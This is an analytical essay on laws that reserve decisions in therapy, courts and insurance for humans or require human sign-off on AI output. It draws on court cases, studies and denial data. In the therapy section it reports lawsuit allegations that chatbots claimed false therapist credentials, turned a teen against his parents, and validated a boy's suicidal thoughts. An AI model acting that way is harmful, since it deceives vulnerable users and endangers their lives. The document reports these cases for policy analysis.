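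Colorado has the most demanding oversight, allowing AI to take part in therapy only in "synchronous, real-time interaction" with both the therapist and the client. The therapist hears what the client says, can interrupt a bad answer, and could hardly supervise many conversations at once. She also spends as much time as she would in ordinary therapy, so the arrangement does little for people who can't find a therapist. Allowing AI to take part is also hard to reconcile with another clause in the same law, which forbids therapists to use AI to "provide, direct, or guide" psychotherapy.

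### California's SB 903 and the veto

California came close to joining these states. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026 with the Illinois rule that only a licensed professional could conduct therapy. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that amendments replaced this rule with restrictions on therapists' use of AI, and later added a ban on advertising therapy that a companion chatbot provides. In July the legislature added the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to the list of things AI could not do. This change allowed AI to make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions if a professional reviewed and approved the result. The bill no longer reserved therapy for humans, but instead banned certain claims and required professional sign-off.

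The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected that licensing law already prohibited therapy by AI, and they feared that the bill would restrict software that directs patients to the right care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) includes their letter. It also reports that the American Psychological Association told the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that chatbots might be escaping the licensing laws because they are not human. If so, existing law may not prohibit AI therapy, and an explicit ban would at least settle that question.

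The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, offered its support only if the legislature amended the bill further, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026). The final version passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message to how broad the restrictions were, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, and invited further work on protecting professional judgment. Under the bill, software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result.

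Newsom's objection has some merit. Many screening cases are easy, and a psychologist who has to approve every one has less time for treatment. But it can be a grave error for software to make a suicidal person wait. A narrower bill could have let software refer anyone for care and required a professional's approval only before it turned someone away or gave them a low priority. Washington's insurance law already makes this distinction between approvals and refusals.

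California still restricts chatbots despite the veto. A 2025 law, AB 489, prohibits AI from implying that its advice comes from a licensed human, and Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians.

### What chatbots do for people, and to them

Some of the best evidence for AI therapy comes from Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In a randomized trial published in 2025, it significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety as well as the risk of eating disorders, DHInsights reports. The researchers compared Therabot with a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations. The trial is good evidence that a monitored chatbot is better than waiting, which is the choice many people face, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot is as good as a therapist or safe without monitoring.

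Earlier therapy chatbots also had some success. Woebot, launched in 2017, gave scripted replies based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which tries to change harmful patterns of thought. In a two-week study of 70 college students, those who used it ended with significantly less depression and anxiety. Another product, Wysa, supports people between sessions with a human therapist. Clients who used its AI tools were three times as likely to complete their therapy sessions, although they may have been more committed to begin with.

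The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says such chatbots are roughly half as effective as conventional cognitive behavioral therapy, mostly in people with mild to moderate problems. It cites a Build MVP Fast blog post for this, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The documented harms are much graver than a weak treatment effect, though most of the accounts are unproven allegations from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. His mother's lawsuit alleges that a chatbot told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of an autistic boy in Texas allege that a fictional psychologist on the same service turned him against them, telling him that his "entire childhood" had been "robbed" from him. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT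 validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from asking his family for help.

A ban on false credentials, like Tennessee's, would cover a chatbot that claims a license, but not the conversations in Raine's case if ChatGPT never presented itself as a therapist. The Illinois act might not cover those conversations either. It defines therapy broadly enough to include almost any attempt to make someone feel better, but its rules on therapeutic communication apply only in "a clinical or professional setting".

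Therapists are also scarce. About 47% of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers, according to DHInsights. In California the figure is nearly a third, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care such as cost, stigma and a lack of providers. None of the bans includes funding for therapy or for training therapists, so their effect on these people depends on what people use instead of AI.

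### Moving to chatbots that don't call themselves therapy

Many people already use general chatbots for help with their mental health. DHInsights reports that about 16% of people have asked a consumer AI tool about their mental health, including more than a quarter of those aged 18 to 29. A Harvard Medical School survey found that about one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health, 60% more than a year earlier. Most of these young users had not told a parent or a doctor.

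The growth is consistent with the worry that bans on therapy products push people toward general chatbots, but it doesn't show that bans caused the growth. Use rose across the country, and only a few states had such laws in the summer of 2025. A better test would compare the change in general chatbot use in Illinois after August 2025 with the change in similar states that had no ban. Some of the data may eventually come from Rhode Island, where a companion law requires chatbot operators to report each year how often their suicide safeguards were triggered.

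Woebot shows how the displacement could happen. Its consumer app served roughly 1.5 million people. It closed in 2025, before the Illinois act, so the ban did not cause the closure. The company had struggled to get marketing authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and faced growing competition from ChatGPT and similar systems. A product marketed as therapy had to satisfy a regulator, while people could turn to general chatbots for comfort without those being marketed as therapy. Therapy bans further disadvantage products marketed as therapy.

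Whether a ban helps the users of a specialized chatbot depends on what they do instead. If we take the committee's rough figure at face value and count the benefit of human therapy as 1 and that of the specialized chatbot as 0.5, a hundred users get 50 units of benefit from the chatbot. Suppose a ban leads 10 of them to find a therapist, 60 to switch to a general chatbot, and 30 to give up. The therapists provide 10 units, so for the group to be no worse off, the general chatbot would have to provide the other 40, or 0.67 per person, which is more than the specialized chatbot provided. If 30 people found therapists and 60 still switched, 0.33 per person would be enough. An average like this can also hide the great harm a bad chatbot can do to a few people. A ban that prevented even a small number of deaths could be worth a considerable loss of ordinary benefit.

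Professional titles are hard to police. California extended its rules on protected titles to AI in 2025, but in August 2026 anyone could still find a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that described itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening", according to CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026).

Some states have therefore started to regulate what chatbots do, whatever their makers call them. Rhode Island will require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots that minors use and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue. Such rules cover more of the conversations in which people have reportedly been harmed, but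 they do not require a human to take part in them.

### Protecting therapists or protecting clients

IDFPR was unusually frank that the Illinois act was meant partly to protect jobs. In its announcement, it promised to protect patients "while also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped shape the act, and its director of legislative affairs called it a win for "professional integrity". In California, the sponsors of SB 903 included a health workers' union and associations of psychologists and family therapists.

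Critics of occupational licensing have long distrusted such alliances. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that medical licensing allowed doctors to restrict their numbers and keep their incomes high. A license can protect clients from incompetent practitioners, but it also reduces supply, raises prices, and leaves some people with no service. The loss is larger when a cheap substitute exists. Experts told Illinois legislators in 2024 to be wary of the idea that AI could be a cheaper alternative to expert care, but for someone who can't afford expert care, AI should be compared with no care.

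In a survey cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, half of psychiatrists and more than 70% of counselors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall. They know the patients and the dangers well, but their opinion can't settle the dispute because they would also lose work to a successful chatbot.

One way to tell whether a law protects clients or jobs is to ask whether it would ever let a safe and effective product enter the market. The Illinois act would not, since it has no exception for a chatbot that passes clinical trials or wins FDA approval. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 5003, would add a limited exemption for research. Vermont's law already exempts studies approved by an ethics or privacy board, which at least lets researchers gather better evidence. The June version of SB 903 went further and allowed a chatbot to treat patients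 directly if the FDA had approved it for that use. By this test, the Illinois act looks more protective of jobs than it needs to be.

Its defenders reply that a license makes someone accountable. A therapist owes each client a duty of care, a legal obligation to act with reasonable skill and caution, and must keep what the client says confidential. A licensing board can investigate her and revoke her license. Scott Parker, who heads the California Psychological Association, told Senator Steve Padilla's office that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that psychotherapy requires.

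This is a good argument against a product that nobody is accountable for, but accountability doesn't have to come from a licensed human. Families are already suing chatbot companies, and SB 1119 makes some of those suits easier. A state could also license the product, require its maker to carry insurance, and withdraw it after serious failures. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm, whereas a therapist can act while there is still time to prevent it. She can notice that a client has stopped answering, phone him, and call for help.

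The argument is weaker for the parts of therapy that AI drafts and a therapist approves, because she may lack the time or knowledge to find the errors she is responsible for. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychiatric Association, 80% of members were moderately or very concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. SB 903 would have addressed part of this problem by making employers ensure that any AI they required therapists to use complied with the law. Therapists would have been responsible for tools they chose themselves. The Illinois act makes the therapist fully responsible for the AI's output even when her clinic chose the software and set her caseload.

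## Judges and lawyers: decisions that only a person may make

Illinois reserved the therapist's conversation with her client for humans but let AI draft the treatment plan. Italy similarly reserves certain court decisions for people. Its first general AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Under Article 15, when a court uses AI, the magistrate alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what measures to adopt. In Italy, "magistrate" covers prosecutors as well as judges.

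These are reserved decisions. Article 15 does not specify who may be a judge, but Italy's constitution may already do so. Gianluca Grasso, a judge at the Court of Cassation, said in March 2026 that "the judge must be a natural person" and that a decision made entirely by AI would be unconstitutional. His remarks appear in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026), a survey of AI in Italian criminal justice.

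The Ministry of Justice regulates the tools judges use in the work that surrounds their decisions. As of June 2026, judges could use only tools the ministry had authorized, which could help with legal research, comparing documents and drafting templates for simple matters. Judges could not use unauthorized general-purpose chatbots for judicial functions or upload case files to outside platforms. Some of the permitted software has a substantial role. In Milan, the GIADA system assigns criminal cases to judges by formal rules. In Genoa and Pisa, a tool built with the Sant'Anna university looks for patterns in past rulings so that a judge can check a new decision against them.

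The Genoa tool raises the same difficulty as Washington's insurance clauses. Under Article 15, a judge who looks up the usual outcome first and then writes reasons to fit it has still decided the case. The article doesn't require a judge to tell the parties which tool she consulted, and it sets no penalty for deferring to one. Article 14, on public administration, is a little stricter because it requires public bodies to make their use of AI traceable. It also makes the human official solely responsible for the result, much as Illinois does with therapists.

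Article 13 allows members of the "intellectual professions", including lawyers, to use AI only for supporting activities, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients, in clear and complete language, which AI systems they use. The law does not explain how to measure predominance. If software writes a 30-page brief in two minutes and a lawyer spends an hour correcting it, the lawyer has contributed nearly all of the time but perhaps a tenth of the text. A client would probably care more about whether the lawyer understood and checked the argument, which the article does not explicitly require.

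### The reserve of humanity

Spanish and Italian legal scholars call rules like Article 15 a "reserve of humanity", meaning a legal ban on fully automated decisions in some area, even where automation is technically possible. The term's best-known advocate is Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona. He took the idea from civil service law, which reserves certain public powers for officials. In his slides *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum proposed in 1976, before the term existed, that only humans should be judges, therapists, soldiers or police officers, because those jobs need wisdom and empathy.

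Ponce Solé (2025), in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, is mainly concerned with discretion, the room that a law leaves an official to choose between several lawful outcomes. He argues that software should not exercise it alone. A system of fixed rules would settle in advance what the legislature wanted someone to consider case by case. English lawyers call this "fettering" discretion. A system that learns from data avoids that problem but has others. It feels no empathy, and he thinks, citing the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, that good decisions depend on emotion as well as reason. Its decisions are often impossible to explain, although citizens have a right to reasons. They also have a right to be heard, which he takes to mean that a human must consider and answer what they say.

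He adds that machines cannot perform abduction, the step from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. His slides give the example of a light that does not work. This argument is weaker now, because a current language model will readily suggest a dead bulb or a tripped breaker, and a way to find out which. An official who needs a plausible hypothesis has little reason to care whether the model reasons as a person does.

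The argument from empathy is more durable, but it could mean two things. Empathy may matter because it helps an official notice relevant facts, in which case software that identified them more reliably would weaken the case for a human. It may also matter because a defendant is owed the attention of someone who knows what it is like to lose one's liberty, and better software would not change that. Ponce Solé relies on both ideas. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), he concedes that AI may reduce human bias and "noise", meaning unwanted differences between decisions in similar cases. He bases the reserve for humans on the precautionary principle and the current state of the technology, so this part of his case has to be argued again as the technology improves.

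He also finds a reserve for judges in European law. A recital in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making must remain a human activity. He reads this as an implied ban on fully automated judgments. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, so Italy's Article 15 is a much stronger legal basis.

Ponce Solé's doctrine prohibits only full automation, so a judge who signs whatever the machine produces would formally comply with it. He recognizes this danger, and his draft statute for Spanish public bodies would require substantive supervision by someone who understands the system, can change the result and has had training against automation bias.

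A serious objection is that people also suffer when a human decides slowly or inconsistently. In *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026) points out that civil cases in Italy take more than three years on average at first instance, among the longest waits in Europe. She argues that AI could shorten these waits by finding precedents and summarizing evidence, and could alert judges when they treat similar cases differently. She therefore thinks Article 15 may be out of proportion to the risk.

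She overstates what the article forbids when she calls it a "categorical prohibition on AI assistance". It reserves the decision for judges but lets the ministry authorize the kinds of help she describes. Her objection is stronger against reserving the decision at all. A builder who is owed €4,000 might well prefer a machine's decision next week, with a right of appeal to a judge, to a judge's decision in three years. Article 15 does not allow the state's courts to offer that choice. A defendant facing prison seems much less likely to accept a machine's decision on those terms, and a narrower rule could treat the two cases differently.

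### A sentence in Virginia and a signature in arbitration

Virginia's HB 1642, enacted in 2025, covers only criminal justice, but it extends beyond judges to prosecution, probation, parole and the supervision of prisoners. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judicial officer "or other person charged with making such decision" to make the decision. The next sentence prohibits any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Khan's survey classed the law as simple human review, which fits the second sentence. The first is closer to Article 15 because it assigns the decision to a particular person instead of only requiring that a human be involved.

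The Virginia General Assembly's earlier version of the law would also have barred an AI tool's recommendation from being "the sole basis" for a decision. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told WVTF (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025) that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on tools that may be biased and opaque. The enacted law omits the clause, so a judge may rely completely on a tool as long as the judge makes the decision. The clause would have made judges look for a second reason, though they could nearly always have found one.

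The law preserves a defendant's right to challenge an AI recommendation by any means existing law permits. But a defendant can use that right only if they know about the recommendation, and the section does not require anyone to disclose it.

Private arbitration has gone further towards letting AI decide cases. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling instead of a court's. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system learned from the association's past construction awards and from expert-labeled examples. It reads the parties' submissions and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator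 then "reviews the AI's analysis, revises if needed", and issues the binding award, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

This is human sign-off by contract, not by law. Both parties have to choose it, and the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award, according to *The AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Part of Ponce Solé's argument doesn't apply when the parties consent, because a company that picks a cheaper and faster procedure for a dispute over a roof has not been denied a hearing. But consent doesn't improve the review. The arbitrator starts with a finished, well-organized draft that argues for one outcome, and has to notice what it left out. The association could have arbitrators record a view before they open the draft, and publish how often they change the draft's result.

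Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026. The association expected to extend it to other kinds of cases later that year.

A court can set aside an arbitration award if the arbitrator did not really decide the case, but someone has to prove that, and a rubber-stamped award that cites real cases looks the same as a careful one. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian ruling that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect overreliance in an award without obvious fabrications.

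### What judges do with a risk score

Judges have been receiving advice from algorithms for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence about whether they defer to it. The advice is usually a risk score, which uses facts such as age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The tools in the older studies were simple checklists that gave judges a number or a category, whereas a language model can supply pages of persuasive reasons.

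From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision. If the score was low or moderate, the default was release without money bail, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. Judges departed from the default about two-thirds of the time. Releases increased only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

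Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) looked at who benefited from those departures. It found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Their discretion introduced a disparity that consistent use of the default would have avoided. Kentucky attached a lenient recommendation to some scores but not others, which allowed Albright's more recent paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In borderline cases, the recommendation made a lenient decision about 40% more likely. Judges still answer for their decisions, but Albright argues that the recommendation gives them cover, because they can point out that they followed official advice if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime.

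Since the early 2000s, Virginia judges have received risk scores at sentencing for people convicted of drug and property offenses, with a recommendation that those at low risk avoid prison or jail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, so judges were taking the scores into account. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

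Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges still treated youth as a reason for mercy. That leniency is an error only if reoffending is the sole measure. Judges who think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old were considering blame, while the tool was built to predict reoffending. This is the best evidence for Ponce Solé's view that discretion involves values as well as prediction, though Albright's finding on race shows that discretion can also let in values that the law forbids.

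These studies compared judges across time or between groups of cases, so other changes could have affected the results. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial in which the case number determined whether the court official deciding on bail saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) and found that providing the score made little overall difference to the official's decisions or to defendants' later behavior.

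*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same trial by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others, examined whether the advice made decisions more accurate. A decision counted as accurate if the official required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have offended or missed court, or did not require it from someone who would not have. The recommendations did not improve accuracy. Decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than the official's, as would decisions made by Llama 3, an open-weight language model. Llama 3 is now old, so this comparison has little bearing on what current systems could do. The trial also had too few decision-makers to establish much about judges in general.

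In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found less favorable results for judges in another court system. They estimated that 90% of judges did not improve on the algorithm's bail recommendations by overriding them, and that most of those judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to the most dramatic details of a case.

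Judges freely disregarded simple scores, at least when the scores conflicted with their habits, so this evidence doesn't look like the over-reliance that Hayes feared. But a high override rate doesn't mean good oversight. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied caught too few errors to make up for the correct recommendations they rejected. A law that gives every judge the same power to override therefore allows the noisy overrides of most judges along with the good judgment of a few. Courts could learn which judges override well by checking how their overrides turned out, although judges would have reason to worry about who else might use such a ranking.

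### Signed without checking

Unlike a score, a drafted opinion is too long for a judge to read in full. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Few offices are more firmly reserved for humans than theirs, since the president nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case in July 2025 after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. That month Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programs in schools. The order had named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research,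 against the judge's policy, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both courts had issued the documents before the usual review.

Neither judge had decided to hand a case to a machine. Judges have long signed opinions that clerks drafted, so in practice much judicial writing relied on human sign-off before AI arrived. The judges' staff used the software, and the rule reserving the judge's office for a person did not cover their work. Italy's Article 15 would have the same gap if a magistrate's assistant used a chatbot and the magistrate did not check the work closely.

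Lawyers have more to lose, because they need a license and US federal rules treat a lawyer's signature on a filing as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, Steven Schwartz wrote a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case became famous, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* notes that courts have since disciplined several others for it.

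Italian courts have been working out a standard for AI-assisted briefs. In March 2025 a tribunal in Florence found that a brief had cited Supreme Court precedents made up by ChatGPT, but it found no bad faith. Six months later a tribunal in Latina was harsher on a lawyer who had written briefs largely with AI. It criticized their abstract and irrelevant quotations and found bad faith or gross negligence, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The Latina ruling is more useful because it penalized irrelevant text. Someone has to read a case to know whether it is relevant, even though a search engine can show whether it exists.

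Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI, mostly citations. It held more than 700 cases by the end of 2025 and was growing quickly. Many involve people who represented themselves and so had no law license at risk. The cases involving lawyers show that a license, a signature and the risk of a fine don't guarantee that anyone has checked the text, but they don't show how often lawyers fail to check.

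To judge how well lawyers' signatures work, one would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI. Seven hundred bad filings would be 7% of 10,000, which would mean serious trouble for the profession, but only 0.007% of 10 million, in which case the signatures might be working very well. The number of bad filings is uncertain too. The database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. It also misses those that a lawyer caught before filing, which would count in favor of human review. A growing total could also mean that more people use AI, or that judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fabrications.

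Courts could get a better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. They could do the same for filings from 2019 for comparison, since lawyers also got citations wrong before they had chatbots. This would measure only the errors that are easiest to find. A brief that describes a real case slightly wrongly could do as much damage, and it takes an informed reader to notice the mistake.

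The withdrawn orders came to light because lawyers on the losing side had the knowledge and the motive to check them line by line. Such a motive is what Sterz and colleagues mean by fitting intentions. This protection is much weaker when the loser has no lawyer. Wingate told Grassley that a second clerk in his chambers would now review every draft independently, and that staff would print each cited case and attach it to the draft before it reached him. Either step would probably have caught the errors in his order, and neither requires the judge to be more careful when he signs.

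## Insurance reviewers: a doctor must approve each denial

Doctors who work for health insurers, usually called medical directors, decide whether a test or treatment is medically necessary, and they sign large numbers of refusals. They may review a case before treatment, as a request for prior authorization, or afterwards, as a claim for payment. Traditionally, a nurse screened each claim before a medical director reviewed it. Software can now do the screening and mark the cases that the insurer could refuse.

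Many states have long required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Insurance is therefore a good place to see how a sign-off rule works after years in force.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, has used a system called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") for more than a decade. For certain tests and procedures, Cigna listed the diagnoses that justified each one. If the diagnosis on a claim was not on the list for that test or procedure, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director. Former Cigna doctors told the investigative newsroom ProPublica in 2023 that they approved these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

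Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

Dopke signed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. The test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

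Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), from a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna states that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not offer another.

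Cigna also argues that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies based on the latest research. The argument has some merit, because comparing two codes takes no medical skill if experts have already decided which diagnoses justify a test. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's answer. A doctor is there to find the patient whose circumstances the policies did not anticipate, and she cannot do that from the codes alone.

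Time per case can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, while the doctor who upheld van Terheyden's refusal may have taken as long as he liked. Averages can also mislead, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on one claim in every thousand and 0.6 seconds on each of the others would average 1.2 seconds too. Regulators would learn more from the share of refusals that a doctor signed without opening the file. Insurers could probably supply this figure easily, since Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled.

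### Refusals that are cheaper than reviews

Denying a claim the traditional way could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars in staff time. Cigna therefore paid many small claims without examining them, according to Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the PXDX system. PXDX made it worthwhile to deny them.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money by refusing them. The savings depended on doctors spending almost no time on each claim. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would require many more medical directors and make medicine more expensive. He is right about the expense, and people would eventually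 pay it through their premiums.

Appeals could correct hasty refusals, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX decision. Appeals are also uncommon in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older Americans. Its insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to figures from the research organization KFF cited by Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

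Insurers therefore reversed about one refusal in ten. The share of refusals that were wrong could be much higher, because nobody rechecked the 88% that went unchallenged. It is unlikely to be as high as 80%, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some reversals reflect new paperwork rather than a mistake by the first reviewer.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over a different kind of software. Its nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient recovering from an illness or injury will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff.

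The lawsuit alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against refusals based on nH Predict, but that only 0.2% appealed. If the allegation is true, about 18 in every 10,000 refusals were reversed on appeal, and the error rate among the rest is unknown. People on social media have described the 90% figure as a "90% error rate".

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. But Potter reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target in internal documents of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, someone with a predicted stay of 20 days could stay at most about five hours longer. An employee working under that target may have the time and knowledge to see that a patient needs another week but still have good reason not to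 approve it.

A Senate investigation found that after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, its refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The timing doesn't prove the tool caused the increase. The order may produce better evidence, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on staff incentives and on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, though not the source code.

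Both lawsuits have survived partly because the insurers had promised human review. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that insurance without the promised review was worth less than they paid, and they want some of their premiums back. In the Cigna case, the judge relied on the company's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

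Neither court has decided whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). By August 2026, two of the original plaintiffs remained in the Cigna case. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes 29 October as the deadline for the equivalent request, with a trial scheduled for November 2027.

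### The laws that followed

California responded with SB 1120 in 2024. Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815, which bans algorithmic denials and appears in Khan's survey. Several more states passed laws in 2026. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, summarizes these laws.

| Law | Main requirement | Would it have stopped PXDX? |
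|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A clinician competent in the medical issues must decide, considering the patient's history; software may not refuse care | Yes, if enforced |
| Texas SB 815 | No denials by algorithm | Probably, if PXDX counts as an algorithm |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed or qualified clinician must make the refusal; AI must consider the patient's condition | No, it covers only prior authorization |
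| Utah SB 319 | A clinician must use independent medical judgment, not dictated by AI | Only if it extends to claims after treatment |
| Georgia SB 544 | A licensed provider must review and approve the refusal | No |
| Indiana HB 1271 | A clinician must read the medical record before an insurer relies solely on AI to downcode a claim | No, it covers reduced payments |
| Maryland HB 820 and HB 1563 | AI must consider the patient's circumstances; insurers must report refusals and any use of AI every quarter | Perhaps, and the reports could have exposed it |

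Georgia's law is the clearest sign-off rule, but it would do the least to prevent rubber-stamping. It lets AI take part in the decision and requires a licensed provider to approve any denial. Cigna's doctors gave that kind of approval 300,000 times in two months. The law also covers only prior authorization, while Cigna's PXDX system handled claims for tests that patients had already had.

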